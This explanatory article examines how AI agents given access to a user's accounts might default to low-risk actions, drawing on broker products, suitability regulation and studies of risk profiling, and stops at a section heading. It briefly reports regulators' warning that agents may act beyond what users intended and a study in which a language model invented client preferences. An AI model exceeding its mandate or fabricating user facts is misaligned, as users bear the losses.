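# Low-variance defaults for AI agents that manage a user's money

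## AI agents with access to a user's money

An AI agent for personal finance is a program, built on a large language model, that can read the balances of a person's accounts, place orders and make payments on instructions in ordinary language. Brokers and crypto exchanges opened their platforms to such agents during 2026. A user's instructions can easily leave out how much risk the agent may take. One way to fill that gap is a low-variance default, a standing rule that an agent without clear instructions about risk keeps to actions whose possible outcomes lie close together.

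Suppose a user has $40,000 in a checking account, spends $3,500 a month and owes $6,000 on a credit card at 22% interest. The user connects an agent to these accounts and types "look after my savings". The instruction is valid, since the money belongs to the user, but the agent could follow it in many ways. It could leave everything where it is, pay off the card, which costs the user about $1,320 a year in interest, open a savings account, buy a stock fund, or buy five individual stocks. If share prices then fell by 30%, an agent that had put the whole $40,000 into the stock fund would have lost the user $12,000, while an agent that had put it into the savings account would have lost nothing. Both would have followed the instruction, so the agent needs some other basis for deciding how much risk to take.

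*Delegated authority* is permission for an agent to act on a user's accounts. The user in the example grants it by connecting the agent. The *mandate* is the recorded statement of what the agent may do, for what purpose, within what limits and until when. In the example, the user has given only a vague purpose, with no limits or end date. The *default* is what the agent does when the user's instructions do not settle the matter. A *departure* is an action outside the default, and it needs its own authorisation. Every agent has a default, because if the developer does not set one, the default is whatever the model happens to do with a vague prompt.

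### Market variance and conduct variance

Suppose the agent puts $20,000 into a stock fund that, over a year, either gains 25% or loses 15%, with equal chances. The user ends up with either $25,000 or $17,000. The average is $21,000, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $4,000. This spread is *market variance*, the variation in possible outcomes that comes from the assets held. It would be the same if a human broker had placed the order flawlessly. A savings account paying 4% would have produced $20,800 for certain, so the user accepts the fund's market variance for an average of $200 more.

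Suppose instead that the agent only has to move $20,000 into a savings account. It does this correctly 99 times in 100, and once in 100 it sends the money to a stranger, who keeps it. Ignoring interest, the average outcome is $19,800 and the standard deviation is about $1,990, roughly half that of the stock fund. This is *conduct variance*, the spread in outcomes that comes from what the agent might do, including its errors. Even without errors, if the same prompt leads an agent to buy a stock fund on Monday and leave the cash alone on Tuesday, each choice may be defensible, but the user still faces a spread of outcomes that nobody chose.

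A low-variance default must limit both kinds of variance. Spreading money over many companies does not prevent a payment to a stranger. An agent that executes an order for a single speculative stock without error has low conduct variance, but the user may still lose most of the money. The two also add up. If the agent with the 1-in-100 failure rate buys the stock fund, and a failure again loses everything, the standard deviation rises from $4,000 to about $4,500.

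Market variance and conduct variance also differ in what the user gets for bearing them. Investors can reasonably hope for some extra return, on average, from holding shares. Nobody earns anything for bearing the risk that an agent will make a mistake, and in the example that risk takes $200 off the average. This is a good reason to keep conduct variance as low as the cost and nuisance of checking allow. Users can reasonably choose different levels of market variance.

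How much risk an agent should take with a user's money depends on the user's *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk they are willing to take, and their *risk capacity*, which is how much they can lose without harm to necessary spending. The two can differ. For example, a retired surgeon with a large pension may worry about a 5% fall that would not change how they live, while a young tenant may be happy to bet next month's rent on one stock.

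The accounts in the $40,000 example give some evidence about capacity. After paying off the card, the user would have $34,000, a little under ten months of spending, and a $12,000 loss would use up more than three months' worth. Whether that would hurt depends on the user's income and job, which the figures leave out. The accounts show almost nothing about tolerance, because someone who keeps $40,000 in a current account may be afraid of markets or may just never have got round to doing anything with it.

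### Fixed rules and interpretation

Automated investing is older than language models. A *robo-adviser* is a regulated service that uses a questionnaire and fixed rules to assign each client a preset mix of exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks), which it rebalances from time to time. The American broker Robinhood runs an automated service that manages portfolios for a small percentage fee. By late April 2026, the service had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, according to the technology news site The Information.

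A robo-adviser with fixed rules produces the same portfolio for every client who gives the same answers. Its conduct variance is therefore close to zero, although a bad rule is bad for all of those clients. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a language-model agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide what counts as dramatic, over how many days to measure volatility, how much to sell and which holdings to sell first. A robo-adviser's engineers would have settled these questions in code before any client signed up, but the agent decides them when it acts and may decide them differently each time.

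People still have a reason to want the agent, because a questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask. In the $40,000 example, an agent that can read the accounts can notice the card debt at 22%. A rule that turns questionnaire answers into fund portfolios will miss that debt unless its designers accounted for it.

According to The News International, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what their users intended, that their many-step reasoning is hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks. FINRA also raised the possibility of herding, in which many agents with the same training reach the same conclusion at the same time. Designers therefore can't assume that conduct errors are independent. A model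 that misreads a common phrase could make the same mistake in thousands of accounts at once, whereas a human adviser who misreads a client harms only that client.

### What customers can use in late 2026

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. The customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch, agents could trade only shares; options and crypto came later.

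The separation applies only to trading. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The guide's sample instructions show how much a customer can leave open. One is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", with no amount or tolerable loss specified. Another is to buy $100 of a stock every time it drops 2% or more in a day. This instruction sets no limit on the total, so if the stock fell for long enough, the agent would keep buying until the account ran out of cash.

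The May launch also included a credit card for agents. The agent gets its own virtual card and has no access to the customer's main card number. The customer sets a spending limit.

Both products suited people who already had an agent and knew how to connect it. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced built-in agents that anyone can set up inside its app. The customer names the agent, funds a dedicated account and picks a model. In a demonstration that Roberts watched for *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026), the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Loops, a feature Robinhood listed as coming soon, would let an agent run a strategy around the clock on one standing instruction.

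Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the agents that week. Robinhood itself said only that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. The 29 million figure is the total number of customers, not the number who use the agents.

Accounts of the confirmation step also conflict. Roberts describes it as something users can opt for, but Robinhood states that approval of each trade "defaults to on" for the built-in agents, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports the same. Robinhood is the better authority on its own settings, so the check applies unless the customer turns it off. Customers who bring their own agents have weaker protection. At launch Robinhood promised them previews of orders only "when appropriate", and their agents can trade without confirmation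 if the user has told them to. The comparison site Finder reports that some of these customers do not have the approval setting yet because it is still being rolled out. For credit card purchases, approval is off unless the customer asks for it.

| Control at Robinhood | Customer's own trading agent | Built-in trading agent | Agent with a credit card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate account or card | Always | Always | By default |
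| Approval of each transaction | Depends on the user's instructions; formal setting not yet available to all | On; customer can switch it off | Off; customer can switch it on |
| Limit on amounts | The sum the customer deposits | The sum deposited, plus any trade limit the customer sets | Spending limit the customer sets |

Coinbase, a crypto exchange, launched a similar product called Coinbase for Agents in June 2026. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can use it to trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital lets the major assistants analyse portfolios and initiate trades on its platform. Roberts lists eToro and Public among the firms that let users connect an agent. Finder describes Webull, where agents can also trade futures, in the same way, but says that Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. The two sources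 may disagree about Public because these products change from month to month.

The News International describes an emerging pattern across platforms, which cap order size, block withdrawals, ban leveraged trades (trades with borrowed money), and require approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. Most of these rules limit conduct variance. Platforms give much less attention to market variance, which they limit only by banning particular types of trade. One example is the ban on leveraged trades. Another, reported by Finder, is that Robinhood's connected agents cannot place multi-leg options orders, which combine several options contracts in one trade.

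None of the controls listed above distinguishes a cautious portfolio from a reckless one within those bounds. The user in the $40,000 example could deposit the whole amount in the agent's account, and an order for one speculative stock would pass the same checks as an order for a fund that holds the whole market. Approval lets the user object, but only a user who can tell the two orders apart will do so. If the order loses money, the customer bears the loss under Robinhood's terms.

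### How people have used AI for money so far

The best evidence on everyday use comes from just before these products existed. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services.

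Bilal and colleagues then sorted the financial conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI. "Inform" covers requests for facts and explanations, "shape" covers advice and analysis, and "act" covers requests to carry something out. A conversation could fall into more than one category. In the United States, 63.5% of financial conversations involved informing, 58.6% involved shaping and 0.3% involved acting; in India the shares were 72.1%, 49.7% and 0.1%. Given the size of the dataset, the "act" group contains about 45 American conversations and 13 Indian ones. Almost all of those were specific instructions, mostly about budgeting and tracking. The researchers also had a category for requests that leave part of the decision to the AI (one of their examples is "Invest my money in the best option"), but its share rounded to 0.0% in both countries.

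Requests such as "look after my savings" belong to that category, so its figure needs careful interpretation. In 2025 ordinary chatbot users mostly had no way to hand over an account, and people seldom ask for what they cannot get. Real examples of delegation were also so scarce that 96% of the examples used to train the classifier for this category were synthetic, and only about 14 were genuine. With so few, the classifier could easily have missed some cases. The participants were also paid volunteers and younger than the general population. The study is good evidence that delegation was rare in 2025, but it gives little indication of how many people would delegate once their broker offered the option.

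Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026 and more than 150,000 by late September. The latest figures, which Finder takes from Robinhood, are about 200,000 customers, still under 1% of the customer base, and more than $1.6 billion in trades. The trade total adds up the value of every trade, so a dollar that an agent invests, withdraws and reinvests counts several times. It is therefore not comparable to the $1.6 billion under management in Robinhood's automated investing service.

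Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, and looking up a share price counts as a use. Roberts describes this as agents "transacting" on Robinhood, but the uses average about 200 per account per day across 150,000 accounts, and are much more likely to be look-ups than trades.

Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information in July that some customers appeared to use these accounts mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against each other. PYMNTS reports survey results showing that 37% of the heaviest AI users already rely on AI as their main tool for managing money. But these users aren't typical, and a person can rely on AI for advice while still placing every order by hand. Customers who hand an agent their savings with a single vague sentence of instruction are probably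 still uncommon, though since September doing so has no longer required technical skill.

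## Finding out what the user wants and what the agent may do

An adviser told by a new client to "look after my savings" would ask questions before touching the money, a step the trade calls fact-finding. The adviser wants to know what the money is for, when the client will need it, what the client earns and owes, how much cash must stay within reach, and how much the client knows about investing. The adviser also tries to gauge the client's risk tolerance and risk capacity. An agent can read some of this from the client's accounts, but much of it concerns future plans and needs that past transactions don't show.

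| What the agent needs to know | What accounts can show | What the agent has to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and horizon | Sometimes a label on a savings account | What the money is for and when the user will spend it |
| Income | Size and regularity of deposits | How secure the job is |
| Debts | Balances at connected lenders | Debts elsewhere, including to family |
| Need for cash | Past spending and recurring bills | Large expenses ahead, such as a tax bill or a baby |
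| Experience | Trades at connected brokers | Whether the user understood those trades |
| Risk tolerance | Weak hints from past behaviour | What loss the user would accept |
| Risk capacity | Savings compared with spending | Dependants, insurance and savings held elsewhere |

In the $40,000 example, the agent cannot tell from the balance whether the user has promised $30,000 of it as a house deposit, or whether half of it belongs to a spouse. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of this problem, in which a program chose portfolios in eight situations involving four invented clients without being told the clients' liabilities. The program optimised faithfully on the information it had, but two of its eight choices failed to meet the client's requirements for available cash.

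The agent can't infer from these facts what it may do. A user who could live with a 20% loss may not have agreed to let an agent buy shares. Technical access doesn't establish permission either, since a Robinhood customer's agent can read accounts it can't trade in. The agent therefore has to ask separately which accounts it may use, whether it may pay debts, move cash or invest, and when the permission ends. It should record each answer in the mandate, with the date and whether the user said it or the agent read it from an account.

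### What the rules require of advisers

Regulators have long dealt with clients who say too little. Their rules are a good guide to what anyone should know before risking a client's money. Whether those rules legally bind an agent that a customer brings to a broker is a separate question.

In the United States, FINRA's classic suitability rule, *2111. Suitability*, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must try to learn the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. The broker can skip an item only with a specific, documented reason for thinking it irrelevant.

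According to FINRA's guidance on the rule, the broker "cannot make assumptions" about facts the customer refuses to provide. The broker may still make a recommendation if the remaining information is enough to judge it. If the customer's objectives appear inconsistent, the broker has to clarify what the customer meant and, where necessary, reconcile the objectives. The duty also applies when a broker makes a trade without telling the customer, because FINRA treats the trade as an implicit recommendation.

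FINRA's guidance defines risk tolerance as the customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for a chance of higher returns. This definition puts tolerance and capacity under one name. An agent's designer should keep them separate, because otherwise the worried surgeon and the gambling tenant described earlier could both be rated "medium".

Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. Regulation Best Interest covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers, so it is the rule that matters for ordinary savers. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put the firm's interest first. The rule was still in force in May 2026. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment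 Request; Extension* (2026), a paperwork notice, reports that about 2,183 firms must comply.

Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers, instead owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. SEC staff think the two standards generally produce similar results. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the two standards advises firms that lack necessary information to "generally decline" to make a recommendation until they obtain it. Contradictory objectives can also leave a firm without enough information. An adviser generally has to keep the client's profile up to date, while a broker mainly has to update it before making a recommendation if there is reason to think it has changed. The bulletin gives the staff's reading of the law and adds no new rule.

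In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers (SEC, 2017; reprinted by the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Investment Adviser Perspectives*, 2017). It describes services that built portfolios from only a client's age, income and financial goals. Some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain their answers, and some services gave their own staff no way to ask follow-up questions. The guidance suggests that firms consider whether their questions elicit enough information to support the advice, but it doesn't prescribe a list of questions or a procedure for blank answers. When a client's answers contradict each other, it suggests that the software alert the client immediately or flag the answers for review. SEC staff also warned robo-advisers that ignore debts or taxes not to imply that they offer a comprehensive financial plan.

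Some firms were slow to improve. SEC examiners found robo-advisers that relied on "just a few data points", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021). Relying on so little information is harder to justify for a language-model agent than for a web form, because the agent can easily ask follow-up questions.

The European Union is stricter about missing information. Its main law on investment services, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), requires a firm to obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives before it advises the client or manages a portfolio. Article 54(8) of an accompanying regulation bars the firm from making recommendations without that information, as Kurz and colleagues note in a review of the law up to 30 September 2026.

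According to the *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), questionnaires should generally not let clients skip a question, particularly about their finances. If a client's answers conflict in a way that matters, the firm should contact the client to resolve it. ESMA's examples are a client who has little experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, and one who has a cautious profile but ambitious goals.

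Some firms use a client's transaction history to fill in the client's answers. In its guidelines, ESMA tells these firms to use only objective, relevant and reliable data, to let the client correct every answer, and not to guess at the client's experience. An AI agent that reads a user's accounts is doing the same kind of pre-filling, and could follow the same advice by showing the user what it has concluded.

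Switzerland handles missing information differently. A Swiss firm that cannot assess suitability must tell the client so in advance, but the provision Kurz and colleagues cite does not itself forbid the service. An agent that works across borders may therefore have to respond differently, depending on the country, when a user leaves the same question blank.

Under a new EU package called the Retail Investment Strategy, advisers will no longer need a full assessment of a client's knowledge, experience or existing portfolio to recommend well-diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. They will still have to assess the client's ability to bear losses, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* reports that Parliament and Council negotiators reached a political agreement on the package in December 2025 and that the Council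 endorsed the final text in June 2026. Linklaters expected publication no earlier than the last quarter of 2026, with most of the changes applying from about the second quarter of 2029.

Under existing rules, firms need less information about a client when less is at stake. ESMA expects a firm to need less detail about the finances of a client who wants a short-term, secure investment than of one with several long-term goals. FINRA accepts that a broker who recommends only easily sold securities may not need to study the customer's need for cash. This gives some support to a low-variance default, since an agent that knows little about its user can justify few risky actions.

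These rules offer only limited support, though. A firm whose client has said nothing must find out more or hold back, and can't treat the silence as a reason to buy a cautious portfolio. A human adviser who holds back leaves the client in charge of the money. An agent with standing authority over an account can also decline to invest, but then the $40,000 stays where it is while the card debt keeps accruing interest. The designer still has to decide what the agent does while it waits for an answer.

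### How far the agent can trust the answers

A completed questionnaire can still mislead. One test of a questionnaire is whether people give similar answers when they retake it. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and retested 109 of them after six months. A general factor that the researchers extracted from people's descriptions of themselves was highly stable. A broker's five-question form will be noisier, because the general factor drew on many more questions.

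Risk tolerance that is stable over six ordinary months can still change in a crash. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2018) compared survey answers from an Italian bank's clients before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients had become substantially more risk-averse on both measures. If an agent asks about risk tolerance just after a fall, the user may therefore want to sell at low prices, and if it asks during a boom, the user may be too enthusiastic. The agent should date each answer and ask again before acting on a sudden change. ESMA similarly advises firms to check profiles that change very often or just before a purchase.

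Questionnaire answers also explain little of what people end up holding. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied Canadian households with financial advisers. Risk tolerance, age, horizon, financial knowledge and other client characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in the share of their portfolios that clients held in risky assets. The adviser's identity explained considerably more, and advisers tended to give clients portfolios that resembled their own. I would not blame the questionnaires alone for the low figure, since advisers may have had good answers and ignored them.

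People also interpret the same answers differently. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie asked bankers at one Swiss bank to score the risk profiles of ten clients from 1 to 5, based on written cases. They also gave the cases to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, 16 times each. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots', and in about half the cases the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because it compares variation among many people with variation across repeated runs of two programs. The chatbots also tended to apply general rules and miss details particular to the client, so they were consistent partly because they missed the same things every time.

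Better wording removes some of the noise from clients' answers. ESMA tells firms to ask what loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. Firms should also ask about clients' income and debts instead of asking whether they have enough money to invest.

An agent with access to a brokerage account has another possible source, the user's past trades. Trades involve real money, so they seem more honest than answers to hypothetical questions. But they can mislead just as badly:

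- A user with $500 of options in a trading app and $200,000 in a pension looks like a gambler to an agent that sees only the app.
- A user who holds on to a falling stock may seem to tolerate risk. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, found that customers of a discount broker sold their winners more readily than their losers, so the holding may only reflect a dislike of admitting a loss.

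Stated preferences can be wrong for other reasons. People misunderstand the terms, answer according to their mood, or describe the investor they would like to be. Models that rely too heavily on stated risk tolerance will carry those errors into the portfolio. The agent also should not expect what users say to match how they trade, since Frey and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said about their risk-taking and how they behaved in tasks with money at stake. A sensible use of past trades is to prompt a question. If a user asks for safety but has been buying options, the agent should mention the options and ask whether the request or the trades better reflect what the user wants for this money. It should not increase risk because of the trades alone.

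### A laboratory test of language models as interviewers

A conversation could avoid some of these errors, because an interviewer can explain a term or notice that two answers clash. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 participants from a university, 60 of whom provided usable data. Each participant read a short story about an invented investor and answered questions as that person rather than as themselves. One investor liked fast-growing healthcare companies, one wanted steady income, and one took risks on undervalued companies. Each story implied three investment preferences without listing them.

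Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, conducted the interviews. It asked questions until it judged that it had covered the target preferences, and the median interview took just over five minutes. The researchers then checked how many of the three preferences the model had captured and compared its results with those of a human financial expert who followed the same instructions.

| Invented investor | Human expert | Language model (average) |
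| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| All three | 85% | 70% |

Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. The expert's scores are rough because the expert interviewed only three participants per profile, each with three preferences, so 89% means eight out of nine preferences.

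Some of the failures began when participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, or companies that depend on the economic cycle with companies that do not. The model compounded these errors by recording preferences that participants had not expressed, which was more likely when they were unsure or contradicted themselves. One participant, for example, wanted stocks that hold up in a downturn but also wanted companies that sell non-essential goods, whose sales usually fall in a downturn. A good interviewer would have pointed out the conflict.

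In the second stage, participants discussed four stocks with the model and then ranked them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation was only 0.11 when the model had no profile of the investor and 0.31 when it had one. With a profile, the correlation was 0.48 if the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 if it had not.

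Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a model with a wrong profile of a user can steer that user towards unsuitable investments. That is plausible, but participants' limited knowledge of investing could also explain part of the effect. A participant who confuses growth and value stocks is likely to give misleading answers in the interview, and would also rank the stocks badly without any help.

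The participants were poor judges of the advice. They rated the advisers with and without a profile about equally on six of seven questions, including trust and overall satisfaction. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted version of the model than a conscientious one, although their rankings with the extroverted version were, if anything, further from the expert's. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood its users.

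Much stronger models are available in late 2026, so the error rates probably do not carry over. The study also measured tastes in stocks and did not test whether a model can find out how much a person can afford to lose. Real users have no script to consult, which could make them harder to interview than the participants were. The most useful lesson for a designer is that an "unknown" option is not enough, because the model invented some preferences even though the researchers had told it to note when it had no information. The agent should also attach the user's own words to each entry in the profile and read the profile back for correction before it acts.

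### Four questions for the $40,000 example

A full suitability questionnaire would be a lot to ask of someone who made a four-word request. The agent already has the user's balance, spending and card debt, so it can begin with the questions whose answers would most change its decision.

1. *Will you need any of this money in the next few years, and for what?* Suppose $30,000 is for a house deposit in the spring. After the deposit and the card debt, the user would have $4,000 left, about five weeks of spending. Shares would then be a bad idea however much risk the user enjoys.
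2. *Is your income steady, and do you have other savings or people who depend on you?* A $12,000 loss would be an annoyance to a civil servant with a second savings account, and could cost a freelancer between contracts the rent.
3. *Do you want advice only, or may I pay off the card, move cash to a savings account, or invest?* This establishes the agent's authority, which the other answers cannot supply.
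4. *If I invested $10,000 and it fell to $7,000 within a year, what would you want me to do?* The agent needs this one only if the first two answers leave money that the user can afford to risk.

If the user doesn't answer the first or second question, the agent should record the answer as unknown, treat the whole $40,000 as money the user may need soon, and buy nothing that can fall in value. Without the answer, the agent can't justify taking a risk, even if the user might be comfortable with one.

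If the third question goes unanswered, the agent should only give advice, because the user hasn't given it permission to act. It can still prepare the card payment for the user's approval and point out that each month of delay costs about $110 in card interest. If only the fourth question goes unanswered, the agent should leave risk tolerance blank in its records rather than enter the middle of the scale, and apply its default level of risk within what the user can afford to lose.

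A user may also give conflicting answers, for example by asking the agent to keep the money safe and to double it by summer. The agent should then repeat both requests, explain why it cannot satisfy both, and wait for the user to choose before investing anything.

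## Bills, emergency savings and debts before investments

An unpaid bill, an empty savings account or a high-interest debt is usually a bigger risk to a household than a poor choice of fund. An agent that deals with these first can reduce the user's risk without taking on market variance, and often leaves the user richer.

Suppose the user in the $40,000 example has a steady job, expects no large expenses, and has told the agent it may pay off the card and move cash. The agent sets aside three months' spending ($10,500) and pays off the $6,000 card balance, which leaves $23,500. How to divide the rest depends on how much risk the user should take.

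The order matters a great deal to someone with $8,000 but hardly at all to someone with $40,000, who has enough for every claim on the money. The order below is a reasonable default, though it is based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

| Priority | Steady income | Unstable income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bills, including the minimum payment on every debt | Bills, including the minimum payment on every debt |
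| 2 | One month's spending in cash | Three to six months' spending in cash |
| 3 | Pension contributions that an employer matches | Card debt and other expensive loans |
| 4 | Card debt and other expensive loans | Pension contributions that an employer matches |
| 5 | More cash, up to three months' spending | Investments |
| 6 | Investments | |

### Leaving enough money for bills

A user with $40,000 is unlikely to miss a bill for lack of money, but an agent can leave too little in the account that pays the bills. For example, the agent might keep one month's average spending, $3,500, in the current account and move the rest to savings. If $2,000 of rent and an annual insurance bill of $1,800 fall due in the same week, the current account is $300 short, even though the user has $36,500 in savings.

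The American savings app Hello Digit had this problem on a large scale. Customers paid $5 a month and gave the company access to their checking accounts. An algorithm analysed each account to calculate when and how much the customer should save, then moved the money to an account in Hello Digit's name, held for the customers' benefit. The company advertised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee", promising to reimburse customers if an overdraft happened anyway.

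The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Hello Digit's transfers routinely caused overdrafts. According to the CFPB, the company received complaints about the overdrafts daily and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards, and it often refused to pay. It also kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' money after promising not to keep any.

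On 10 August 2022, the CFPB issued an order that banned Hello Digit, LLC from misrepresenting the tool, fined it $2.7 million, and required it to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused (CFPB, *Hello Digit, LLC*). The order was a settlement, so no court tested the findings (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company*, 2022).

At $35 per overdraft fee, $68,145 would cover fewer than 2,000 requests, which suggests that Hello Digit had already paid most of the valid ones. But those customers first had to notice the fee and ask for the money back. The CFPB's announcement doesn't include the number of transfers, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 70,000 requests.

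All these transfers went into savings, so the harm came entirely from conduct variance. A transfer that is $50 too small costs the user about 17 cents a month in lost interest at 4%, while one that is $50 too large can trigger a $35 fee. An agent should therefore leave well over its best estimate of the coming bills. It could take the largest monthly outflow of the past year, add any new bill it knows about, and move only the money above that total. For the user in the example, leaving $5,000 might be enough.

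### How much cash to keep

The buffer should be in cash because people sometimes lose their jobs when share prices are low. If the user had put the $10,500 into a stock fund and it fell by 30% before a layoff, the remaining $7,350 would cover about two months of expenses instead of three. Even without a layoff, a user with no buffer might have to charge a $2,000 car repair to a card at 22%. Paying that off over a year would cost about $250 extra.

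Three months of expenses is a conventional target for emergency savings, and the US Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, which reports a survey of American households, treats it as one common measure of financial resilience. In 2025, 55% of adults said they had set aside that much. Another 15% could have covered three months of expenses by borrowing, selling assets or drawing on other savings, and 30% could not have covered them by any of these means. Only 21% of adults with family incomes below $25,000 had set aside three months of expenses, compared with 75% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

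These answers are self-reported and not entirely consistent. Only 50% said they could handle an expense of $2,000 or more right now using only savings, fewer than said they had three months' expenses put away. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people may be counting assets such as retirement funds toward the three months, which they would use during a long spell without work but not for a sudden bill. An agent should count only money the user can reach within days and without a penalty.

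The survey also found that 9% of non-retired adults who had been laid off had cashed out money from a retirement account in the previous year, compared with 4% of other non-retired adults. Those who had been laid off were also about twice as likely to have cut their regular contributions. The figures don't separate people who had a buffer from people who didn't, so they can't show whether three months is a better target than two or six.

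A designer can start from three months of spending and adjust it to the user. The user in the example now spends $3,500 a month. If only $2,500 of that goes on rent, food and other necessities, $10,500 would cover those necessities for more than four months.

### What repaying the card is worth

Paying off the card saves the user $1,320 over a year if the balance would otherwise have stayed at $6,000. The same $6,000 would earn about $240 in a savings account at 4%, a rate that the consumer finance site NerdWallet (2026) found at a few banks in late 2026. At the national average of 0.39%, it would earn $23. CBS News' *High-yield savings accounts* (2026) notes that these accounts are federally insured and carry no market risk, but repaying the card is just as certain and leaves the user $1,080 better off than the 4% account.

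Shares are a poor alternative too. The stock fund from the first section either gains 25% or loses 15% in a year. With $6,000 in the fund and $6,000 still owed on the card, the user would be $180 ahead after a good year and $2,220 behind after a bad one.

The 22% rate in the example is ordinary. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* (2026) gives an average rate of 22.36% in August 2026 for cards on which banks charged interest. The CFPB's *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2025) gives higher averages for 2024, 25.2% for general-purpose cards and 31.3% for private-label cards, which carry a shop's name. The average cardholder's balance in 2024 was about $5,300.

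Because the averages differ so much, an agent should take the rate from the user's own statement and check that the balance is accruing interest. A user who pays the statement in full every month, or who has a 0% introductory rate, saves no interest by paying early.

The same comparison works for other debts. In August 2026 the average rate was 11.90% on a two-year personal loan and 7.54% on a five-year loan for a new car. Repaying either loan early saves more than a 4% savings account would earn, unless the lender charges a large penalty. Repaying a 3% mortgage early saves less than the account would earn. A user can reasonably choose to keep the car loan and buy shares in the hope of earning more than 7.54%, but an agent with no instructions about risk should prefer the certain saving.

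Many people nonetheless hold cash and card debt at the same time, which economists call the credit card debt puzzle. The Federal Reserve's survey offers some indirect evidence of this. About 70% of adults could pay a $500 expense from savings, but only 63% would pay a $400 expense with cash or with a card they pay off at the next statement. So at least 7% would borrow, sell something or leave the expense unpaid even though they have the money. The Federal Reserve says some of them may want to keep their cash for other expenses. That can be sensible for someone with $1,000, but it hardly explains why the user in the example keeps a card balance, since they would still have $34,000 after paying it off.

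### When income is unstable

A user who pays off a credit card can usually borrow the money again, but only if the issuer hasn't cut the credit limit. The issuer has the most reason to cut it when the user's income falls, which is also when the user needs to borrow.

Suppose the user had $12,000 instead of $40,000. The agent could clear the card and keep $6,000, or it could pay $1,500 off the card and keep $10,500. If the user then goes three months without income and the card still works, both plans end with no cash and $4,500 of debt, ignoring interest. If the issuer has cut the limit, the $6,000 runs out after about seven weeks, while the $10,500 lasts all three months.

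That protection costs $810 a year, because the user pays $990 in interest on the extra $4,500 of debt and earns $180 on the extra cash. If the user has a one-in-ten chance of losing both the income and the credit in the same year, the protection is worth buying only when being $4,500 short would do more than $8,100 of harm. At one in four, the threshold falls to $3,240, which an eviction could easily cost. So a civil servant would probably do better to repay the card, while a freelancer between contracts might do better to keep the cash.

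With the full $40,000, a freelancer can set aside six months' spending ($21,000) and pay the $6,000 card debt, which leaves $13,000. In either case, the agent should find out how secure the income is before it pays the card, since that payment is hard to reverse.

### Pension contributions that an employer matches

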